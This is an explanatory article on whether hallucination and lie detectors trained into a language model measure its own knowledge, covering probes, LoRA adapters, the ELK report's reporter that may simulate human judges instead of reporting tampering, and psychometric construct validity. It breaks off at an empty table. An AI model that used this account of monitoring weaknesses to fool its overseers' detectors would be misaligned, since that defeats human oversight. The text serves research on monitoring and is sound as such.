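# Validity of internal-state detectors that are trained into the model itself

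## Detectors that read a model and detectors trained into it

An internal-state detector estimates a language model's state from the numbers the model computes while it runs, rather than from the text it produces. Researchers have built such detectors to tell when a model is hallucinating (making up a fact), lying, about to get a question wrong, or having its computation tampered with. Some detectors read the model without changing it. Others are built by training the model itself, so the numbers they read are partly a result of that training. People judge both kinds by how often they are right, but high accuracy need not mean the same thing for each.

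### Reading a model from outside

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. The tokens pass through a stack of layers (a large model might have 80), and at each layer the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. This vector is called the activation, or hidden state, and is written *h*. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

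Suppose the model is writing a biography and has just produced a year of birth. Does anything in *h* at that token distinguish an invented year from a correct one? To find out, a researcher collects many such tokens, labels each one as invented (*y* = 1) or correct (*y* = 0), and fits a linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for invented years and low for correct ones.

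Fitting a frozen probe leaves the model's weights unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers and insisted that measurement must never influence the model. In software, this means that the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the error, stops at *h*. With *h* fixed, fitting the probe is also a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and the result reflects the activations more than the luck of the training run.

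A linear probe's accuracy measures only how well one flat cut through the space of activations separates the two classes. The probe can miss information that is present but not linearly separable. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information about the lion, but a person could recognize it in time to escape only from the photograph.

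A probe outputs a number, and its user must pick a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of correct tokens that trigger the alarm, and recall is the share of invented tokens that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC (area under the curve) allows detectors to be compared without picking a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

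### Letting the gradient into the model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. If a researcher fine-tunes a model for detection, the gradient runs past *h* and on into the weights that produced it. Most builders of detectors do this with a cheap method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices beside them. Where a layer used to multiply its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, it now computes

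$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If *W* is a *k* × *d* matrix, then *B* is *k* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*, where the rank *r* is far smaller than both *k* and *d*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000.

LoRA training usually starts with the adapter matrix *B* at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method, explains. The adapted model is therefore identical to the base model at first, and every later difference between the two comes from the adapter's training. Switching the adapter off restores the base model, unless *BA* has been merged into *W*.

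The difference between the two kinds of detector shows in what the training is free to vary. Write θ for the base model's weights, Δ for the changes to them, and ℓ for the error on a single example. A frozen probe solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\ \sigma(w \cdot h_{\theta}(x_i) + b)\big)$$

and a trained-in detector, in its most common form, solves

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\Delta}\ (1-\lambda)\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\ \sigma(w \cdot h_{\theta+\Delta}(x_i) + b)\big)\ +\ \lambda\, R(\theta+\Delta)$$

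*R* is a penalty meant to keep the model's ordinary outputs unchanged, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a loss of this form in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They tried two penalties, the standard next-token prediction loss and the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's.

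Adding Δ under the minimum changes what the labels do. With the usual cross-entropy error, the gradient with respect to the activation is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w$$

If the detector scores an invented year at only 0.3, the gradient with respect to *h* is −0.7*w*. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes *h* further along *w*, towards the "invented" side. For a correct year, it pushes *h* the other way. Unlike a frozen probe, a trained-in detector passes this gradient to the adapter, which learns to produce activations that lie further apart along *w* when their labels differ, while *w* itself is still adjusting to them.

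The penalty *R* depends only on outputs, so an adapter can change *h* along directions that barely affect the next token while barely increasing *R*. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning small models so that their hidden states would predict whether an answer was correct. The loss it describes has no such penalty, yet answer accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points across all the tasks, while the detector's AUC rose by 0.12 on medical exam questions. Unchanged behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model's representations haven't changed.

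HARISSA also shows why "frozen" has to refer to the base model. The team fitted its final detector, an ordinary logistic regression, without changing the weights any further, but they had already fine-tuned the model to make correctness readable. The last step alone would make this a frozen probe, but for interpreting the score it is a trained-in detector, because the fine-tuning shaped the activations it reads.

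### Four designs

The joint loss above trains a detection head, which is a small classifier, together with an adapter. In HARISSA, for example, linear heads on the activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer supply the training signal for a LoRA adapter. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) restricts this design by appending a special token to the prompt and letting the adapter act only at that token. The generated text can never use that token, so the answers are identical to the base model's and the loss needs no penalty.

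A detector can also change the activations directly and leave every weight alone. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the residual stream during a forward pass. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used such vectors to change what the model writes, for instance to make it angrier. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) instead train a vector *v* to separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones. Once the model has finished its answer, they replace the activation *h* at a middle layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and let the remaining layers run. They then check whether the final activation is closer to the truthful cluster or the hallucinated one. Because *v* is the same for every text, it cannot distinguish the classes by itself. The separation depends on how the later layers treat activations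 that already differed, and these may have differed in something other than truth.

A model can also learn to describe its internal state in words, so that its own text is the detector's output and no separate classifier is involved. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to say whether someone had injected a steering vector and which concept it represented. The training examples are the reports that the model should give.

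In the remaining design, used by Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) in *Split Personality Training*, the detector is a LoRA adapter that is off while the model answers and is then turned on to review the answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the answer under review, but it can still change the activations the review depends on.

### Why change the model at all

Probes that leave the model unchanged are a strong baseline, so altering a model for the sake of a detector needs a justification. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The company has deployed such probes in the public version of Gemini.

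The usual reason for training a detector into a model is accuracy. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues argue that training shapes a model's activations for producing the next token, which doesn't necessarily make them convenient for judging whether the answer will be good. Park and colleagues make a similar argument about truth. The gains vary. IntroLM predicts whether a model will answer correctly. Compared with a classifier on the unmodified model's last activation, it raised AUC from 0.810 to 0.863 on questions over long reference passages, and from 0.871 to 0.891 on a mixture of shorter ones. In HARISSA, the detector that reads the finished answer gained between 0.06 and 0.12 on the three tasks, while the one that reads the prompt gained at most 0.04.

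One reason to read activations is that it takes little extra computation, an advantage some trained-in detectors keep. The model computes its activations anyway, so a monitor needs little more than the final multiplication by *w*. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that capturing one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion parameters added no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. A detection head whose adapter stays on during generation can score each token as it appears, early enough to stop a wrong answer midway. The trained vector and the after-the-fact reviewer need further computation after the answer is complete, so neither can interrupt it.

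Another appeal of training a model to report in words is that it can describe a problem nobody listed beforehand. A probe gives only one number for one property, which somebody had to choose and label in advance. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter across many fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known quirk, so that each copy would describe its own quirk when asked. They then applied the adapter to copies with behaviours that were not in its training, and in many cases those copies described their behaviours correctly.

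### From 0.87 to 0.90

Obeso and colleagues built a detector to tell invented names, dates and citations from real ones in long factual answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A linear probe on the unmodified model reached an AUC of 0.867. With a LoRA adapter in the layers below the probe, the AUC was 0.905. Out of a thousand pairs of one invented and one real item, the probe without the adapter ranks about 133 in the wrong order and the probe with it about 95, more than a quarter fewer. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the adapter raises recall from 65% to 72%.

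The improvement may have come from information already in the base model. Its activations may have encoded whether it had guessed, but in a form that no linear probe could read until the adapter changed it. Or the model may have learned something new from the labels, which in this study came from another language model with web search. For example, it might have learned that page numbers in citations to obscure journals are usually false, without any access to whether it had made up a particular one.

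Under either explanation, AUC should rise by the same amount on test questions that resemble the training questions, but results should differ on other questions. A detector that reads the model's own uncertainty should keep working on subjects that nobody has labelled, to the extent that the model's uncertainty covers them. One that has learned which kinds of text annotators mark as false should repeat the annotators' mistakes and become less accurate when the model's fabrications no longer look like the labelled ones.

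Researchers have interpreted this sort of gap in opposite ways. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent who did what to whom in a sentence, treats the gap between a frozen probe and a fully fine-tuned model as what fine-tuning had to teach. The whole rise in AUC from 0.867 to 0.905 would then be new learning. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) treats a LoRA adapter as a kind of probe that lightly disturbs the frozen weights and gives the most direct access to what they contain, which would make the whole rise a result of better measurement. These are assumptions about what the gap means, and neither paper presents its own as a finding about hallucination detectors. The AUC figures are compatible with both.

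The semantic-role study also estimates how much of the fine-tuned model's performance was available before training, by dividing the frozen probe's performance above chance by the fine-tuned model's. For the hallucination detector, the same calculation gives 0.367 / 0.405, or about 0.91. This ratio compares only total performance, so it cannot show that the adapted detector still relies on whatever the frozen probe found, or that nine tenths of the detector was present before training. Training may have kept the original signal and added to it, or it may have built a different mechanism that gives mostly the same outputs.

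## What could count as the model's original knowledge

Whether detector training kept an original signal or built a new one depends on what the base model had beforehand, and "the model already knew" is a loose phrase. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes researchers' use of the word "knowledge" for language models as somewhat haphazard, and its survey found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions. Someone who says that a base model already knew which birth years it had invented could mean any of five things:

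1. The information is computable from the input. Some procedure could sort invented years from correct ones given only the text.
2. It is decodable from the activations. A classifier of some kind, trained on *h*, could sort them.
3. It is linearly decodable. A single direction *w* is enough.
4. The model uses it. The information affects what the model writes.
5. The model believes it. The model holds some years to be true and others false, in a sense close to the ordinary one.

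The list runs roughly from weak claims to strong ones, though a model can use information that no linear probe can read.

### From the text to a linear probe

We learn almost nothing about the model from the fact that a label can be computed from the text. A birth year is right or wrong regardless of the model, so a procedure with unlimited knowledge could label every year from the text alone. But some labels can't be computed this way. If someone injects a steering vector during a forward pass, the injection doesn't change the prompt, so no computation on the prompt can reveal it.

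Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to state the next two claims exactly. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. To a reader who can't break the code it carries none. They therefore define information relative to a set 𝒱 of predictors that an observer is able to use:

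$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve given *X*, and *H*(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest without *X*. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller 𝒱, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

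A model's activations are a function of its input, so they can't contain more Shannon information about the label than the text does. The layers change how much of that information a limited predictor can extract. The claim that a label is "decodable from the activations" is therefore empty unless the decoder is limited. Early layers still carry the identity of each word, and a decoder as large as the model could start from those identities and redo all the model's computation.

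Requiring linear decodability can exclude information that an activation contains. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, *u* and *v*, each 0 or 1, and a year is invented exactly when they differ. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the invented years at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the rest. A linear probe scores no better than chance, although the activation fully determines the answer. A probe with one small hidden layer can easily separate the two groups.

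What a model "knows" depends on how one reads it, and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge relative to a scoring method. Knowledge of a fact is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the method scores the correct answer higher. On about 1,700 factual questions and three open-weight models, a linear probe on the activations found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

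### Information the model uses

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

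In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. They then split the activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it on 6%, and removing random features flipped it on 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did (a relative shift of 0.24, against 0.05).

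The comparison favors the shared features because the team picked them partly for their influence on the answer. Even so, it suggests that the features a probe weights most heavily may have little effect on behavior. In a test on 800 statements, taking the features out changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. This pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest. A feature can therefore influence an answer without having the kind of influence one would expect of a belief.

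### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on claims where the model ought to have true beliefs. The reasoning is that if beliefs are worth attributing at all, true ones should help explain why the model does well. But on any dataset with agreed answers, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on plain factual statements. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

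*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. A high reading for "Paris is in France" should come with a low one for its negation, and rewording a sentence should change nothing. A researcher can check this without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent readings can't be high for both "even" and "odd". Coherence is limited as evidence because a detector that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would also give fairly coherent readings. Perfect coherence is also too much to expect, since *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in models' probability judgments, though most needed only modest adjustments to become coherent.

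*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth differently for every topic, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a topic without already having labels for that topic.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in a way appropriate to a belief. This is hard to test because what anyone does with a belief depends on their aims. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from having true beliefs, even though they say opposite things.

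A trained-in detector's accuracy is weak evidence that it found a belief, because the training loss rewards accuracy directly. The usual loss doesn't reward use or coherence under negation, so meeting these standards would be stronger evidence.

Researchers can also look for beliefs without examining the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney disease screening. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. This number ranked the held-out answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

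### A model that always answers YES

Some of the five claims are true and others false of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave it 1,200 logic questions about whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half had been made invalid by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half.

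A linear probe on layer 18, trained on 29 logical structures and tested on a thirtieth, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Probe AUC rose gradually across the layers, from at most 0.60 in the first few to at least 0.95 by layer 16. Validity is therefore linearly decodable, but the 0.964 overstates how much logic is involved. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, because a negated conclusion often looks implausible on its own. When the invalid conclusion instead kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the score fell to 0.592 without the premises and was 0.915 with them.

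The model may use this verdict even though its answers suggest otherwise. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate word a score, called a logit. The margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. But the margin was positive on all 1,200 questions, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES. Subtracting a single constant, fitted on other logical structures, from the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

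The margin is a linear function of the model's last activation, with the same weights the model uses to choose between YES and NO. It is in effect a probe that nobody fitted to validity labels, so its 0.887 can't have come from those labels. This makes it better evidence of original knowledge than the fitted probe's 0.964. It also shows that a gain from training can be misleading. Someone who fine-tuned this model and saw its accuracy rise from 50% to 81% might conclude that the training had taught it logic, but shifting one number has the same effect.

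Whether the model uses the verdict depends on what counts as behavior, because the verdict correlates with the output probabilities but makes no difference to the answers. Villuri and colleagues did not alter the verdict inside the model to see whether the margin changed, so they showed only a correlation between the two.

The case for belief is weaker. The probe scored at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures, but these are all logic questions in one format. When the team negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, the model's accuracy fell to 38%. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were on invalid conclusions, where the right answer was now YES. An invalid conclusion seems to have made the model more likely to answer NO, whichever question was asked. A belief would have combined with the question to give the right answer. On the original questions, Smolin and Wilder's method would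 find no belief, because the model's answers never vary and so there is nothing to infer a belief from.

### Where a trained-in detector's score comes from

Write *D* for the labelled examples, and mark with a subscript whatever depends on them. A trained-in detector's score is then

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(w_D \cdot h_{\theta + \Delta_D}(x) + b_D\big)$$

A frozen probe's score has the same formula as a trained-in detector's, but without Δ, the adapter's changes to the weights. Both scores depend on the input *x*, the base weights θ and the labels *D*. In a frozen probe, the labels determine only a direction and a constant, together a few thousand numbers, and the direction can pick out only what the base model has already computed. In a trained-in detector, the labels also determine Δ, which usually has far more numbers. Because the adapter acts before the model produces the hidden state *h*,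 it can compute things from the text that the base model did not. When the detector gives a correct score, the information behind it may have come from the base weights or from the labels, and the attribution problem is to determine which.

Testing on new examples solves only part of the problem. Gekhman and colleagues require that a scoring method not be fitted on any fact it will be tested on, so it can't memorize the answers from the labels. But a detector can still learn general patterns from the labels, such as that page numbers in obscure citations are often wrong, and apply them to citations it has never seen.

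A detector that draws on the base weights may use general knowledge that any good model has, or it may use states particular to this model on this occasion, such as whether it recalled a date. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned models with LoRA to predict whether a model would answer an exam question correctly, given only the question. Llama3-70B reached 77.6% accuracy at predicting its own success, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 78.2% at predicting Llama's. When the two models could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both its own and Llama's, apparently because it knew more of the material. A detector trained into a model can therefore predict that model's errors well without using any information private to it.

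A model's activations do contain some information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack, at least for factual questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained frozen probes to predict one model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's. Both kinds of probe did about equally well over all questions. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can predict one model's errors by tracking the other's. On the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. If that is typical, most of a hallucination detector's AUC could come from information about how hard the question is.

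### Elicited, sharpened and installed signals

In the example of the invented birth year, let *r* be the strength of the model's memory response during retrieval of the date. It is high when the model recalled a year and low when it guessed.

Suppose the base model already represents *r* along one direction of its activation at the layer the detector reads. The detector learns to read that direction during training and flags low values of *r*. This signal is elicited because it depends on information that the base model already represented in the same form, so a frozen probe would have worked just as well.

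Suppose the base model computes *r* at layer 20, but later layers overwrite most of it before the detection head at layer 60. A frozen probe at layer 60 detects *r* only faintly. An adapter can learn to carry *r* forward so that the head reads it clearly. AUC rises, but the entire gain still depends on *r*, so this is a sharpened signal.

Finally, suppose the person who labelled the data relied on a reference book that gives wrong birth years for forty families, with no pattern to which ones. The model recalls the right years and *r* is high, but the labels mark those years as invented. An adapter with enough capacity can learn the forty names and write a new direction into the activations that marks them. This direction is an installed feature, because the base model represented each name but had nothing that grouped them. On other members of those families, the detector will repeat the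 book's errors even when the model recalls the dates correctly.

A single detection head can add up all three. The boundaries also depend on the set of predictors 𝒱. In the earlier example with *u* and *v*, an adapter might add a new number that is 1 when they differ. The adapter has sharpened a signal if the base model counts as having whatever a small nonlinear probe can read, but it has installed a feature if only linear probes count. With no limit on the decoder, the base model would count as having everything computable from the text, so nothing would count as installed. A claim that a detector merely elicits knowledge therefore means little unless it specifies which predictors could have found that knowledge in the base model.

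Ordinary fine-tuning shows the same range. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on the identifier codes of medical terms. The model learned the codes more accurately where it already had some latent knowledge of them, and the paper suggests that training in those cases adjusted a weak association rather than building one from nothing. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction for behavior, between making already accessible behaviors more likely and making new ones accessible. It warns that training on demonstrations can do either. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal measure of the difference.

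### The direct translator and the human simulator

A signal can come from the base model and still be about the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known account of how this happens. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, but people watching the predicted video would see what looks like a safe diamond.

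The obvious remedy is to add a second head, which the report calls the reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough that they can be sure. The reporter has the same design as a trained-in detector, since it shares the model's computation and learns from labels.

Two different reporters would do well at this training. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and converts that into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and answers with that. People are always right about the training scenes, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when the answer matters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*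 illustrates this with two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. Both worlds produce the same footage, so a human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 scenes out of 1,000, a perfect direct translator is marked wrong on those 10, while a perfect human simulator is marked right on all 1,000 because it predicts the mistakes too.

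The hallucination detector has a similar problem, except that the labeller is a language model that searches the web instead of a human. The detector could read *r*, or it could be a simulator that predicts what the labeller would find. Even flawless labels favor the simulator, because they record whether a year is true, while *r* records whether the model remembered it. A lucky guess is labelled "correct" despite a low *r*, and a widespread error that the model learned from its training text is labelled "invented" despite a high *r*. Each such example trains the detector slightly away from reading *r*.

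The human simulator could consist largely of knowledge the base model had before the detector was trained. Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor already has to model human behavior, and that a reporter trained together with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. Such a simulator would pass a test that traced the detector's signal back to the base model.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that the gap between what models represent and what they report is now an empirical question. They cite findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that activations can reveal a false statement when the text is misleading. These findings suggest that models have knowledge a direct translator could report, but they don't show which of the two reporters a given training run will produce.

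### Which model the detector measures

One objection is that no knowledge is original in an absolute sense. The "base model" in a detector study has usually been through both pretraining and chat training, which put features into it just as detector training does. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, using a method that learns one dictionary of directions shared by both versions. Artifacts of the standard method cast doubt on some features that had looked new in chat models, but an improved method still found features specific to the chat model, including one for false information. A probe that reads that feature gives an elicited signal relative to the chat model, but the feature is installed relative to the pretrained model. Some of the ability to detect injected vectors also seems to arise only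 in post-training.

The objection is right that "original" must refer to a particular point in training. For the always-YES model, the choice of point hardly matters, since Villuri and colleagues found the same bias towards YES, and a margin AUC of 0.91, in the version from before instruction tuning. Where it does matter, the checkpoint just before detector training is a good choice because the detector's labels can't have shaped anything in it. If a feature in that checkpoint agrees with those labels on new examples, the agreement is evidence about the model rather than a result of training the feature to match them. This reason is weaker when an earlier stage of training used similar labels, for instance to make the model more truthful.

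The other, practical objection is that what the base model knew may not matter if a company deploys the model with its adapter always on. The adapted model then both writes and scores the text, and nobody talks to the base model. Smolin and Wilder raise the related question of whether beliefs belong to a base model, a single conversation or a persona. They found that models' beliefs shift enough during a chain of reasoning that it can be useful to treat separate runs as holding separate beliefs. By the same logic, an adapted model could have beliefs of its own, and an installed feature could be one of them if the model used it to decide what to write.

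This is largely correct for a user who only wants the alarm to be right, and to whom the signal's origin matters only as a guide to where the alarm will fail. But many detectors are presented as showing why a text is wrong, namely that the model was guessing. To the extent that the penalty *R* keeps the model's outputs unchanged, the adapted model invents the same birth years as the base model, most likely for the same reasons. An installed feature that affects only the alarm isn't one of those reasons. And if the adapter is turned on only after the model has answered, for the review, as in *Split Personality Training*, the guessing happened in the base model.

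## Construct validity and instruments that change what they measure

Psychologists faced a version of the attribution problem long before language models had detectors. An anxiety test produces a score, but nobody can measure the person's anxiety directly to check it. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. The committee's main new idea was construct validity, or whether a score measures the property its users think it measures.

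### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to affect their test scores. A school that only wants to predict exam grades doesn't need a construct, because it can check the test by correlating its scores with the grades. Anxiety has no equivalent standard to check a test against, because even a psychiatrist's rating is a fallible measure.

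In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any claim about what the test measures. Someone who says it measures proneness to anxiety must also predict other things, for instance that scores will rise with friends' ratings of tenseness (a correlation of 0.45 in the example). The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws connecting a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network.

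For a hallucination detector, the construct might be that the model guessed instead of recalling. If the detector measures guessing, its score for a birth year should be higher when few texts mention the person and when the model's answer varies across repeated attempts, and it should fall when the prompt supplies the year. A detector that measures only how obscure the person is would also score higher when few texts mention them, but its score would stay high after the prompt supplied the year.

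Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which resembles detector training. Following the psychologist Gulliksen, they say that a test whose scores rise with coaching is a good measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also makes pupils better at schoolwork, and a poor one if it raises only the scores. Detector training looks like the second case, since the penalty *R* discourages any change in the model's ordinary outputs while the detector improves. However, a coach wants every pupil's score to go up, while detector training widens the gap between two kinds of answer. An adapter that carries a faint memory signal forward to a later layer is more like a teacher who improves a pupil's handwriting, which lets the exam measure the pupil's knowledge better without adding to it.

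An instrument can become better than the standard its makers built it on. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers over touch because they found regularities in the readings that touch had never revealed. Samples of one material melt at almost the same reading, and gas pressure rises almost linearly with it. A detector trained on imperfect labels might surpass them in the same way, but not by agreeing more closely with new labels from the same labeller.

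### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity is a property of what people take scores to mean, not of the test itself. *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) reports that the American testing profession's official standards similarly define validity by how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On this view, asking whether a detector is valid makes sense only for a stated interpretation and use. The AUC of 0.905 that Obeso and colleagues reported is good evidence for reading a high score as "this name, date or citation is probably false". It is weaker evidence for reading it as "the model was guessing", and it hardly bears on the reading "the model knew it was making this up".

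Messick describes two ways for a score to go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a detector trained on names, dates and citations underrepresents hallucination if its users expect it to catch faulty reasoning too. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the score. One form is irrelevant easiness, where clues in the test let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. The logic questions of Villuri and colleagues contained such clues, since a probe could often identify an invalid conclusion without access to the premises. Irrelevant variance is a greater danger for trained-in detectors than for frozen probes, because an adapter can learn to detect clues in the text that the base model never represented.

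Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought construct validity to computational systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that grade other models' output. It distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. When a language model labels the training data for a detector, its random mistakes mostly add noise. But if it marks a citation as invented whenever the source is missing from the web, its mistakes follow a pattern that the adapter can learn. The test labels contain the same mistakes, so measured accuracy goes up as the detector learns to repeat them.

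The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, says that a model used to classify text only has to agree with human coders or some other accepted standard, while someone who claims that a model's inner processes resemble human thought has to intervene on those processes and show that they produce the behavior. Lin calls it a category error to support the second kind of claim with the first kind of evidence. As an example, Lin cites GPT-4, which scored 97.5% on one version of a test of whether it understood other people's false beliefs, and 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. High accuracy can therefore support the claim that a detector flags answers that are likely to be wrong, but it cannot establish that the detector shows when the model knows it is lying, because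 that is a claim about the model's inner processes.

### Agreement with the right measures, and only those

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between very different ones. So if a detector is retrained from another random seed and gives the same scores, this shows only that it is reliable.

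A measure should correlate with other measures of the same trait (convergent evidence) and correlate less with measures of different traits (discriminant evidence). A well-known test of social intelligence failed the second requirement. Its three subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used different methods, so the results gave no evidence that it measured a separate trait.

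Campbell and Fiske check both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Suppose a researcher scores thousands of a model's answers for falsehood (how likely the claim is to be false), uncertainty (how unsure the model was) and topic (how obscure the subject is). For each trait, she fits a frozen probe to the base model, trains a detection head with its own adapter, and asks the model for a rating. The correlations in this table are invented. Italics mark pairs that measure the same trait by different methods.

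| | Head: falsehood | Head: uncertainty | Head: topic |
|---|---|---|---|
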